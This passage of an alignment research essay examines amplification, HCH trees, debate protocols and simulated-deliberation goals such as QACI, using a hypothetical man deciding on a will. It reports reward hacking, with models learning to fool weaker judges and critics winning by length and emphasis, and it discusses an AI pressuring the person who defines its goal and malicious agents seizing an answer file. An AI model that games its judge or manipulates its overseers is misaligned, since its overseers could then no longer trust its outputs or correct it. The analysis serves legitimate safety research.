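But members with strong biases can pull a mixed group away from the average of its members' views. In another simulation by Navarro and colleagues, 95 per cent of learners had no bias about whether to follow a grammatical rule, and 5 per cent had a very strong bias in favour of it. On average, learners initially expected about 52 per cent of sentences to follow the rule, but the chain ended up following it almost 80 per cent of the time. When learners chose the most likely hypothesis instead of sampling, nearly everyone had adopted the rule by the hundredth step. The unbiased learners adjusted to whatever they heard, while the strongly biased ones hardly adjusted. If Hugh deliberates about his will with his sister and a neighbour, the person least willing to listen may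 have the most influence over it.

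## Can an argument win without being right?

An argument spreads through Hugh's tree by convincing people, unlike a mood or a framing, which can spread without anybody defending it. So an argument has to get past the judgment that Hugh relies on to catch mistakes. Suppose a copy near the bottom writes two pages arguing that a promise carries no weight if the friend will never learn that Hugh broke it. The copy above him looks for a mistake, finds none and changes his mind, and so does the next. They may all have learned something, or they may have met an unreasonably compelling argument, which convinces people for reasons unrelated to whether it is right.

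### How far apart are persuasion and accuracy?

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people, then checked the accuracy of about 467,000 claims the models made. Training a model to persuade increased its effect on opinions by up to 51 per cent, and instructing it to use a particular strategy did so by up to 27 per cent. Both methods worked largely by getting the models to use more information, but where they made the models more persuasive, they also made the claims less accurate.

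Many of the claims were accurate, so people were not always wrong when they changed their minds. But a copy of Hugh with one day to read a report full of facts and figures may also be persuaded by how much evidence it seems to contain.

### Can Hugh judge an argument without reading it?

In October 2016 Christiano proposed a defence called security amplification, which combines reasoners so that inputs that make them judge badly become harder to find. Unlike voting among reasoners, which deals with random failures, it deals with failures that a particular input causes every time. Christiano measures progress by how hard such inputs are to find, rather than how many exist, because a system that searches for whatever wins Hugh's approval will tend to find the cases where his approval is unreasonable. If each round of security amplification makes the search ten times harder, six rounds turn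 a search of a million attempts into one of a trillion. Trainers would alternate these rounds with distillation. This could remove weaknesses that the model inherited from Hugh, but not those that training introduced.

Christiano suggests meta-execution, in which no one sees the whole input. He illustrates it with a person who breaks down on reading the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, a copy of that person is told only that there is a sentence with a certain list of words. For each word, there is another copy who has seen it and can answer questions about it. One copy works out that the sentence denies something about somebody, another that the thing denied is an activity, and so on. Together they can understand the sentence although none of them reads it. An attacker can't just send the phrase, and has to create a situation in which the copies are likely to write it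 themselves. The copies can make this harder by varying their wording at random.

Taking every message apart word by word would be extremely slow, so Christiano proposes repeating the process. One round splits a thousand-word message into sentences, and a later round splits the sentences into words.

Arguments are harder to handle this way, because somebody has to decide whether the conclusion follows. Christiano hopes a copy can do this partly in the abstract, by asking whether conclusion x follows from premises a and b without unpacking all three. His test for a bad evaluation resembles the Reflection principle. If Hugh learned he would hear an argument, evaluate it correctly and come to believe x, he could believe x straight away. So an evaluation has gone wrong if Hugh, fully understanding how it went, would not think it should have persuaded him. A second copy can therefore review the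 first one's steps. If one step was "the friend never finds out, so nobody loses anything", the reviewer may notice that it already assumes only felt losses count.

But the argument might also convince the second copy as it does the review, and a third copy that reviews the review. An argument that passed at every level would limit what security amplification could do, because an attacker would only have to find that one argument, however many rounds Hugh ran. Christiano struggled to think of a plausible example of a plainly wrong argument like this, and suspected that an argument that survived so much scrutiny would be convincing for reasons that people endorse. That presumption is fair if each review can bring in a new consideration, but much weaker if every reviewer is a copy of Hugh with the same blind spot, because later reviews then add little to the first.

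Some judgments can't be broken down. If Hugh is asked whether it would be wrong to break a promise to a dying man, he may answer within twenty seconds and have no further reason to give. Christiano's own example is a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes a person panic and answer irrationally. He proposed changing the argument around the intuition so that it depends less on one such reaction. For instance, Hugh's copies could put the same choice to him in several less frightening ways. If Hugh gives the same answer each time, Christiano isn't sure it still makes sense to call the intuition a weakness.

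Christiano later added a note saying that the general approach still seemed plausible, but that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own. One obstacle, raised by the prize-winning reader eric_langlois, is that a tree can run a harmful program even if each worker sees only innocent fragments, so the copies can carry out a bad argument even though none of them sees it.

### Messages that people feel they must pass on

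A large enough tree can produce a bad argument by chance, without an attacker to write it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who is sceptical of splitting problems up in this way, gave an example in a discussion with Wei Dai. Somebody far down the tree ignores the assigned question and replies instead with an argument that they say the person at the top urgently needs to hear. Readers pass the message up if they feel compelled to, and when they receive several such messages, they choose which to send on. The message that reaches the top may be the most contagious of an enormous number. Wentworth calls this memetic selection, after "meme" in the sense of an idea that spreads by copying.

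In the tree with ten levels and ten queries per person, the bottom level has a billion copies. Suppose one in a thousand of them writes an urgent message, for a million messages in total. Readers at each level pass an ordinary message up 30 per cent of the time, but a hundred of the messages are so gripping that readers pass them up 90 per cent of the time. If the messages don't compete for space, about 20 ordinary ones and 39 gripping ones reach Hugh after nine hand-offs. The gripping messages' share therefore rises from one in ten thousand of those written to about two in three of those that reach him.

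Selection can also favour the truth. If each reader independently throws out half of the false messages and keeps all the true ones, a true message is 512 (2⁹) times as likely as a false one to survive nine hand-offs. But the readers are all Hugh, so a false message that gets past the first reader because of some weakness of his will probably get past the other eight, and the factor of 512 shrinks towards 2.

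Dai doubted that experience with real organisations tells us much about HCH. People in a company have different interests, which give them reasons to distort who gets the credit, and their time is expensive. Copies of Hugh share his aims, and the tree has as many of them as it needs. Wentworth replied that the start-ups he had worked at, with about twenty people who mostly wanted the same thing, still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Even well-meaning people tend to leave out evidence against their answers, and an answer spreads more easily without it. Dai's point weakens the analogy with companies, but memetic selection can still happen as long as readers find some messages harder to ignore than others.

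Wentworth was less worried about a tree of people who expected the problem. He thought copies of himself would watch for contagious messages, but he wasn't confident. He noted that most people probably think a society of themselves would work better than existing ones, and that most are probably wrong. He would be much more optimistic if the copies could run experiments. Experiments would help with a question about a care home's fees, but it's harder to see how one could help Hugh decide how much weight to give a promise.

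### Could the tree acquire goals of its own?

A process that plans how to spread can adapt to its readers, so it depends less on luck than a message that just happens to be gripping. In 2019 Christiano considered whether goal-directed reasoning could arise inside HCH without anyone asking for it. Suppose Hugh's copies want to run a charity well, so they try millions of sets of instructions and keep the one that gets the most done. That set might contain a planner that pursues an aim nobody chose and has worked out what Hugh's copies like to read.

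One defence would be for the tree to understand such a planner better than the planner understands the tree. This is the idea behind universality, which the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, introduces as the property of an agent that "knows everything that any other agent could know". A larger agent can always know more, so Christiano's version requires only that the system be better informed than any simpler computation. If a simpler computation plans to trick the system, the system also knows whatever the plan relies on, so there is no reason to expect the plan to work. This protects less against a planner that has spread over a large part of the tree, because that planner is no longer simple compared with the rest.

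A related reason for hope is that spotting a manipulative message may take about as much skill as writing one. If a manipulator drafts a thousand messages and sends the one it expects to work best, an equally skilled checker will make the same prediction and can raise the alarm. Memetic selection breaks this symmetry because the winning message emerges from a billion copies trying out the alternatives, without anyone predicting that it would work. To spot it, a checker would need a skill that no member of the tree has.

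These worries apply directly to imitative amplification, in which a model is trained only to copy what an amplified person would say. Evan Hubinger defended it in 2020 by arguing that perfect training would produce HCH, and that HCH is plausibly trustworthy. This is a good answer to the worry that a system will learn to please a judge, but it doesn't rule out an HCH tree that selects for contagious messages, because the model would faithfully copy that tree too. Whether the tree selects for such messages depends on how the people in it treat the messages they receive, which training those people could at least influence.

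### Flaws that nobody can find

An argument can also win because it is too large to check. This came up in tests of debate, where two debaters defend different answers and a judge picks the winner. A debate follows only one path through the same kind of tree that HCH explores. With a branching factor of 2 and 30 levels, the tree holds over a billion questions, of which the debate covers thirty. Those thirty are enough if the honest debater always knows which branch contains the mistake.

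*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics problems, such as how a ball moves on a string. The judges had to do well on a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they were careful but not experts. At first the dishonest debaters won by being vague or by changing their definitions as the debate went on. New rules mostly stopped this. For example, a debater could expose a changed definition by questioning an opponent's teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. The dishonest debaters then found a tactic that the rules didn't stop.

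To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a related statement A that has about a 50 per cent chance of being true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which to attack. The debater defends each assertion in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, only one of them false. A judge who checks twenty at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding it.

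Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. A quick test can show that a huge number has smaller prime factors without finding any. A dishonest debater denies this by claiming that there are none below some number X and none above it. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but to say which, they would have to do part of the work of factoring the number, which may be hopelessly slow. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool anyone for long, because the dishonest argument looks so different from an honest one, a difference they could not see in the physics debates.

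Honest arguments can be long and fragile too. One honest physics argument had around thirty steps when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to side with the honest debater. Even at 99 per cent per step, a thirty-step argument has only a 74 per cent chance of being right if errors are independent. So in both the honest case and the dishonest one, the judge sees a long argument in which every step checked looks fine, one debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says there is probably a mistake somewhere.

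The honest debater may know only from experience that the conclusion is false, as a physicist can feel that an approach will get messy. Experts can be justified in believing far more than they can prove to a layperson one step at a time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 essay, makes the same point about AI systems, whose own calculations may be short even when the version a person could check is too long for them to write out.

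Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem and expect it to limit amplification as well as debate. In amplification, it arises when a question is split into parts that include some the helpers can't answer. Nobody can always tell a bad split from a good one without unpacking the whole tree. Hugh's copies don't want to deceive him, which removes the most obvious source of bad splits. But a tired copy may assume A in good faith, and if the resulting argument is striking enough, memetic selection can carry it to the top of the tree. Hugh could then check twenty steps of a thousand-step case against his promise, find all twenty sound, and still be wrong to accept the conclusion.

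### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, only says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether the number is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. This continues until a subclaim is small enough for a person to check. The prover scores points when it is right about the direction of the estimator's error.

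Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator answers that one must be false and that each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover then gains little by challenging any one of them, because whichever it picks is probably true and the estimator's probability is only 0.1 too low. If the prover does the same again, the error falls to about 0.01, and the prover's possible gain falls with it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can keep the prover's reward low on average, even if neither can find the flaw.

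An honest prover is sure of winning only under two further assumptions. It must be able to answer every subclaim correctly itself, and its argument must be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

P(the main conclusion changes) ≤ ρε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies have found effective. A quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. With ε at one quarter the conclusion can flip for certain, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all of its twenty steps has a ρ of 20, because an error in any one step is enough to flip its conclusion.

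The guarantee also weakens quickly with depth. The honest prover's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument. For a ρ of 4 and a depth of ten, this minimum is about one four-millionth of a point, and the estimator needs far more computing power to be accurate enough for such a small reward to matter. An early version of the proof defined stability incorrectly. Three later co-authors found the mistake and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

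The protocol rejects unstable arguments, whether or not they are true. Barnes has replied that this does not solve the original problem of telling honest unstable arguments from dishonest ones. Still, rejecting both is a sensible default for Hugh. A proof that only total happiness matters may depend on every one of its premises, while the case for keeping his promise may rest on a dozen considerations, several of which he could give up. The protocol would be more likely to reject the proof, and a prudent person would be wary in roughly the same way of a clever argument for abandoning a friend.

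None of this protects Hugh from an unreasonably compelling argument, because the protocol treats human judgment at the bottom of the tree as correct. If people systematically misjudge claims that sound cold, a prover can choose warm-sounding subclaims, and an estimator that gives the true probabilities will lose points.

### What models learn when they have to convince a judge

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train language models under the prover-estimator rules, using questions about long reading passages. The training failed: the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn in training. But their models were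 small, with at most eight billion parameters, their trees were shallow, and they didn't measure obfuscation. The result shows that the protocol is hard to implement, but it is little evidence on whether the protocol would work with models that can split up a claim sensibly.

A simpler form of debate has done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, judged by a weaker model that never saw the correct answers. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The stable accuracy is probably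 more valuable than the higher peak, because on questions without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

The critic could also win without being right. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues got their good results only after limiting critiques to 150 words. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's summary of the same study, reports that even then the critic pointed out real mistakes but also used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that the judge must reject a solution with a catastrophic flaw. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic sometimes agreed with a solution in its first reply and denounced it in its last, when the other side could no longer answer. A weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions, even though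 the solutions kept improving.

Hugh could impose a word limit on his copies too. It would stop them from winning just by writing more, but Kenton and colleagues warn that a short limit prevents a critic from making a subtle point clearly. Short notes already favour simple theories over careful exceptions, and a word limit would increase that bias.

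## Is one long line of thought safer than a tree?

In a tree, a message passes through many readers before it reaches Hugh. If he did all the thinking himself, he would remember why he had reached each conclusion, and nobody would have to summarise his promise in two lines. But he would need to keep going for thousands of years, and by the end he might be a very different person.

### One person with an unlimited computer

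Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) proposed a goal for an AI based on this kind of deliberation. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find the right goal instead of stating the goal itself. In Christiano's version, a mathematical model of one person's brain, fitted to scans, uses an idealised computer with no limits on time or memory. The simulated person thinks for as long as they like and then outputs a single number. The AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

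The person can make the number depend on what the AI does. For example, Hugh could write a program that works out whether the AI treats people well and returns a high number only if it does. The AI reasons about how the deliberation would probably end instead of running the whole thing, which would take far too long. People can reason this way too, and can be fairly sure that the deliberation wouldn't end in favour of torture.

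Christiano claimed that this was the first precise goal he knew of to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI pursuing it without other restrictions would not obviously do something terrible. He didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

A reader of Christiano's summary, *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, asked what the isolation would do to the person. The reader worried that someone locked in a box for life to decide whether Brad should be cured of cancer might become resentful, fall mentally ill after ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would soon build themselves a very pleasant place to work, and could create a community from copies of themselves or other people.

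This deals with loneliness, but it gives the person a lot of power over what they become. The same reader pointed out that early choices about the surroundings would influence later ones, so small differences at the start could lead to very different conclusions. Hugh might also create attractive company and put off the question forever. Another reader thought the task was far too hard for one person, who would have to recreate other people, organise them into a productive society, and keep everyone's values from drifting, including their own.

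Christiano himself suggested another way the person's values could drift. The person would quickly realise that they were in a hypothetical situation, and might then care more about hypothetical people. After a few centuries, Hugh might feel that his simulated friends deserved the AI's help more than the family he left behind, which would probably horrify the Hugh who agreed to the experiment.

### One moment, used again and again

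Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, restarts the person instead. Suppose a user named Hugh has his computer generate a gigabyte of random data, called the question, and later saves a file called the answer. The AI uses the question, which contains no information about Hugh's values, like a serial number to pick out this stretch of his life from everything else in the universe.

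Hugh then starts the AI. Its goal is to maximise whatever utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) the answer file would have contained if the question had read "what should the utility function be?" In Leake and Persson's formal version, *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, the answer scores the AI's possible actions instead.

One interval is too short to solve ethics, so instead of a finished rule, the hypothetical Hugh can write a formula that amounts to "ask me again, with these notes as the question". The next Hugh starts at the same moment with the same memories, reads the notes, adds to them and passes them on. Nobody fixes the number of steps in advance, and any Hugh can start several successors instead of one. Leake compares this to sending messages to one's past self at one particular moment.

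A single chain is fragile because one accident can ruin it. Critics imagined that, millions of steps in, the user might be hit by a truck on a walk, or spill coffee on the keyboard and save nonsense as the answer. If each interval has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident, a chain of a million intervals has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding one. Leake suggested asking a thousand copies slightly different questions at each step and filtering out garbled or missing answers. This would deal with most accidents, but it would make the relay much more like HCH. Leake accepted that strange ideas could spread through such a network, and replied only that this seemed unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising.

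### What carries over between steps

| | Tree (original HCH) | One continuous person | Relay of restarted copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Each copy works for a day, then stops | Whatever the person can retain | Each copy knows only the notes and Hugh's original memories |
| Channel between steps | A question and a written answer | A whole state of mind | Up to a gigabyte of text |
| Fatigue and isolation | Each copy starts fresh | Can build up for centuries | Each copy starts fresh, among familiar people |
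| Contact with the world | Depends on the simulation | Only what the person simulates | Ordinary life, but always the same short period |
| Who can notice a change | Copies with Hugh's original values | The person whose values have changed | Copies with Hugh's original values |

A gigabyte file lets one copy of Hugh tell the next much less than its size suggests. It holds about a billion characters, or roughly 170 million words. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, Hugh would need almost four years to read it all, and in one day he could read less than a thousandth of it. The file can include programs, an index or a searchable encyclopedia, so the rest can still be useful, but Hugh has to trust whichever earlier copy decided what he should read first.

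Restarting Hugh protects his values in a way that a continuous life can't. Suppose his position on some moral question moves each day by a random amount, with a standard deviation of one unit. If he lives continuously and nothing pulls him back, his typical distance from where he started is √n units after n days, which is about 1,900 units after ten thousand years. In a relay, every copy begins at Hugh's original position, and the notes carry him only a fraction λ of the way to his predecessor's. If xₙ is the position after n days and eₙ is the day's random change, then

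xₙ₊₁ = λxₙ + eₙ,

and the typical distance settles at 1/√(1 − λ²). This is about 2.3 units if λ is 0.9, and about 7 if it is 0.99.

Like rereading Hugh's original statement, this protection weakens discoveries as much as mistakes. With λ at 0.9, only about a third of a discovery's effect remains after ten steps, unless the notes contain an argument that convinces each new copy. The relay mainly loses changes that Hugh can't put into writing. For example, spending three years nursing his mother might change how he sees his duties to her, but the next copy would only read about those years.

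For the same reason, a commenter who was otherwise fairly hopeful about HCH called long moral reflection one of the tasks least suited to it, unless each person had much more than a day. People would probably have to change a lot during such reflection, but HCH keeps replacing them with copies who haven't changed. The tree does better on problems that split neatly. One defender gave the example of buying a house. A person with enough time could visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities, but many copies could visit one each and compare notes. It is much less clear how Hugh could divide the process of becoming wiser among his copies.

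A continuous person can change in this way, but may also change for the worse, with nobody who holds the original values there to object. Armstrong expected that he would fail to preserve his own values using only the resources inside a simulation, although he thought other people around him might help. In the relay, a fresh Hugh can at least be shocked by what he reads, though whether he is depends on how the previous copy worded it.

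### Could something outside influence the answer?

The 2012 proposal gives the AI a reason to interfere with the person whose judgment defines its goal. The AI is designed to maximize a number, so it would benefit if Hugh wrote a definition that was easy to satisfy. It can't act inside a hypothetical deliberation, but Hugh's computer is powerful enough to simulate the AI that will act on his answer. If he runs that simulation, he will see how the AI has chosen to behave, and it may have chosen that behavior to influence him. For instance, it could offer to make the real world pleasant if he returns a high number. One participant in the discussion under *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* thought this was "a pretty strong argument" against the whole approach.

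Another participant replied that the AI can't influence Hugh if he doesn't listen to it. The deliberation should take no outside input and output its result blindly. Hugh should then avoid simulating this AI for the same reason he should avoid running any other dangerous program, so the objection adds no new problem. The objector accepted this.

The reply is sound up to a point, but it relies on Hugh's self-control. Christiano expected the people inside to eventually simulate the AI and watch it reasoning about them, because this would help them decide how to score it. They are supposed to wait until they know how to do this safely. If their values or caution drift before then, they may look too early.

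Leake's scheme partly avoids the problem because the interval ends before the AI starts, so the AI can't change what happened in it. But the AI still has to identify the right interval. According to *QACI*, a post about this problem, the AI or even distant aliens could fill the universe with fake intervals that match the description. The proposed remedy is to consider only intervals that come before the first instance of the AI. Leake and Persson also favour matches that are close in time and require each answer to carry a long identifying signature.

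The AI would still have some doubt about which interval is the real one. One reader of the proposal supposed that it gave 5 per cent of the probability to hypotheses in which something malicious had written the answer. If the AI averages the scoring rules from all the hypotheses, the malicious ones can influence everything it does. If it follows one hypothesis picked at random, the malicious ones have a 5 per cent chance of complete control and a 95 per cent chance of no influence. Leake and Persson's formal version uses an average, but they mention a bargaining rule that might make it harder for some scoring rules to threaten others.

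Neither method helps if a problem starts inside the interval. Over enough repetitions, somebody in one of the simulated worlds might build a dangerous AI, which could take over the answer file and ask for as many paperclips as possible. Leake said they had to hope this never happened.

### Would our own research do any better?

A commenter told Steiner that a faithful imitation of people would fail only where their own research would fail too. The same defence applies to all of these schemes. Simulated deliberation only has to be as safe as having the same people think about the same questions in real life, which is a lower bar than proving it safe.

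The argument is strong when the imitation closely resembles the research it replaces, but most of the proposals differ greatly from real research. If the simulation is accurate, the commenter's remedies of a mixed group and longer turns are a good answer to Steiner's worries about identical minds and short messages.

But the group can only be so varied. The commenter didn't want to include the whole world, because a harmful AI built somewhere in it would probably leak into the system. They later said this leakage was a bigger problem than they had first thought. So the simulated community has to be smaller and more carefully selected than the real one, which brings back some of the sameness that Steiner worried about.

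Real researchers may have to decide within a few years, while a simulated relay might run for a million steps. Even if both drift at the same rate, the simulated people can drift much further before anybody uses their answer.

Armstrong thought that the word "simulation" makes people less critical. If someone proposed locking AI safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years, everyone would see the flaws, yet a similar plan sounds reasonable when the house is virtual. Real research also gets feedback from colleagues and the wider culture, which keeps its moral judgments connected to ordinary life. A commenter replied that real life may soon become strange enough to make people's values drift anyway, in which case a well-designed virtual environment could be the safer place to think. Forethought similarly argues that human values are likely to change dramatically over long periods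 anyway, so ending up with alien values isn't a special drawback of handing decisions to AIs that pursue what is good.

These replies show that avoiding simulation doesn't avoid drift, but not that the two kinds of drift would be equally bad. A short, sociable simulation would much more plausibly match real research than a solitary one that lasts ten thousand years. One commenter described a virtual copy of a pleasant town, where at least thirty people, and ideally a few hundred, would live with friends and family for about five years while they worked on the problem. If the simulation ran fast enough, only a week might pass outside it.

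Armstrong would also limit what the simulated people think about. He thought that asking what he would do after considering morality for ten thousand years risked value drift. He thought it much safer to ask ten copies of himself to spend a week each trying to prove or disprove ten theorems, because the work gives them little reason to change their values and other people can check the proofs. By that standard, Hugh could safely ask his copies to work out the tax on his estate. Asking them whether to keep his promise is much riskier, but that is the kind of question people wanted long deliberation for.

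### Do people converge if they think for long enough?

Christiano hoped to let reflection run until it had "converged adequately". This only requires predicting what people would conclude, so it doesn't need a theory of how human minds or values are structured. If Hugh's views are still changing after a century, he can also take another century, and a temporary mistake does no harm if he corrects it before giving his answer.

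Wei Dai was less confident that time would be enough. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) argues that a good long-term future depends on answering many hard philosophical questions correctly. One way to succeed would be to solve all the important ones before building the AI. A long simulated deliberation postpones that work, but someone in the simulation still has to do it. If Hugh can't tell good answers to a moral question from bad ones, another thousand years may only make him more attached to a mistake.

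Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, agreed that this was a real problem but wasn't sure how important it was. In the discussion under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he was most optimistic that alignment would succeed and that enough of the people overseeing AIs would care about getting the answers right. A commenter suggested that solving philosophical problems well enough for a pretty good future might be fairly easy, even if the best possible future required answers that were very hard or impossible to find. Another reply accepted Dai's argument as a reason to work harder on philosophy, since people could otherwise lose a great deal of value, but not as evidence that efforts to get a pretty good future were doomed.

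Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as good enough. Forethought notes that people with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, and that many apparent moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But Forethought thinks this supports only very limited kinds of convergence. Hugh's copies might all agree that his mother should be safe and comfortable, but never agree on how much a promise weighs against a stranger's happiness.

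There is little direct evidence about what would happen over thousands of years. One commenter on Leake's proposal was 60 per cent confident that almost everyone would reach nearly the same values if they were rational enough and had good enough decision theory. Another doubted that even one person's values always settle in a single place, and guessed that the result depends on the person's environment. If so, whoever designs the simulated town or writes the first page of notes influences the answer.

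More time and more runs don't remove a weakness that every copy of Hugh shares, and the strange setting could add new ones. One sceptic argued that nobody could be confident about such a process without understanding metaphilosophy, which here means how philosophical reasoning works and when to trust it. That understanding might be instructions for people to follow, but natural language is vague and people have undiscovered weaknesses. It might instead be a formal method that a computer could apply, but the sceptic thought people were very far from knowing how to build one.

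## What do experiments with people show?

Nobody has run HCH, and nobody could run an exact version with real workers. In strong HCH, several copies can go back to the same moment in another copy's thinking and question him from there. As Ought points out, experimenters can't save a person's state of mind and resume it several times. They have to give each new message to a different person, who catches up from written notes. The closest experiments therefore use groups of different people, and each resembles only part of the tree. Experiments on splitting up work mainly test what such a group can do, while experiments on chains and group discussion give more evidence about values.

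### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay in which volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that require some insight and a working program. In one puzzle, the task is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player spent ten minutes on a puzzle, then handed their notes and code to someone who had seen neither. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving math problems by relay* that 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four.

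Most of the relays were short, so this result is a less clear failure than it looks. Near the end of the experiment, Ought (2018) counted 281 turns, or about seven turns (70 minutes) per puzzle. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes, so many relays stopped before one person could have finished. Some of the players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

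The longest relay had 41 players and still failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that was still there at the end. Each player had ten minutes, which wasn't long enough to understand a large program and find the bug. A long chain stays mostly sound only if later workers repair earlier errors, and these players didn't, even though they all agreed on what counted as a correct answer.

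One player recalled opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. Turns went best when the notes set out a small job that the next player could do without understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. This is some evidence for HCH's approach of delegating small questions. But somebody has to identify such jobs first, and finding a bug often meant understanding both the puzzle and the code.

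Passing on more explanation doesn't always help. Goldhaber and Evans mention an experiment in which people passed on strategies for using a tool, with limits on what they could transmit. When people also tried to pass on a theory of why a strategy worked, the next person sometimes did worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too soon. If Hugh's copies pass on their reasons along with their conclusions, the next copy may be less likely to look for a different argument.

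### Splitting up questions

Ought also tested trees, in seven one-hour sessions in late 2018. Each session had seven to ten people from AI research organisations, who mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each person usually had 90 seconds for one piece of a question. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took these groups at least one or two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought thought the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably, and judged that splitting up the work was "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

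In 2019 Ought switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the judging of answers. It did so because interesting tasks had needed extremely large trees of subtasks, and because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with Sudoku. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the new experiment as a game. A judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers. One was honest and the other tried to trick the judge, though neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions. For each question, a new judge chose between the experts' replies in the same way.

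These trees also grew too large. In one game, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought had hoped that players would discover good ways of questioning the experts as they tried to win, but many of the players' strategies worked only under the rules of this game. Players also made careless mistakes, so Ought planned to give each piece of work to several people and let them vote.

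### Judging one step of an argument

In the next experiment, experts completed each argument before anybody judged it. One expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the whole argument failed if the group rejected any step.

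Ought (2020) collected 2,722 judgments and reported these results:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Steps with smaller claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges could therefore catch some bad arguments without seeing the whole. But Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates after looking at the data, to let few false claims through. Under a different rule that used the median judge and a stricter threshold, accuracy in the last row fell to 55 per cent. The results also don't show whether two levels of argument work better than one. This is a serious gap in the evidence for HCH, which depends on extra levels being useful.

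The best rule for the deepest arguments was to reject a step if almost any judge thought it very unlikely to hold. This worked because the judges disagreed a lot, and one often noticed a flaw the others had missed. Hugh's copies would probably disagree much less, so their verdicts would be more consistent, but fewer of them would doubt a step that the others accepted. The judges also tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50 per cent on most steps, even when the claim was false.

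Ought then looked at individual mistakes under a more moderate rule. Nine false claims got through, and in eight of them the judges hadn't noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. One example was the claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists, whom the supporting quotations called "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but no short quotation did.

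The same rule rejected twelve true claims, six because the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. A critic can spend two paragraphs making a film sound wonderful without ever calling it good. Hugh's reasons for keeping his promise may likewise come from thirty years of small kindnesses, none of which would alone justify giving his friend any money. If each copy sees one kindness and reports that it creates no obligation, Hugh may conclude that he owes his friend nothing, even though every report is reasonable.

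### What did the failures mean?

John Wentworth, who warned that gripping messages would spread up the tree, thought the relay had failed in the way anyone with experience of companies would expect. In a 2022 post that he described as deliberately one-sided, he wrote that a participant had told him the shared notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating one another's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn. He compared this to a business owner, who knows what a contract is for, drafting it with a lawyer, who knows the law. Wentworth would expect an owner who also knew the law to write a much better contract. He thinks people still have no good general solution to this problem, though they have had strong reasons to find one for centuries.

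The relay's failures support him, but some of its successes came from more than one person's work. On a puzzle called Prize Strings, three attempts reached the right answer by quickly building on what earlier players had done.

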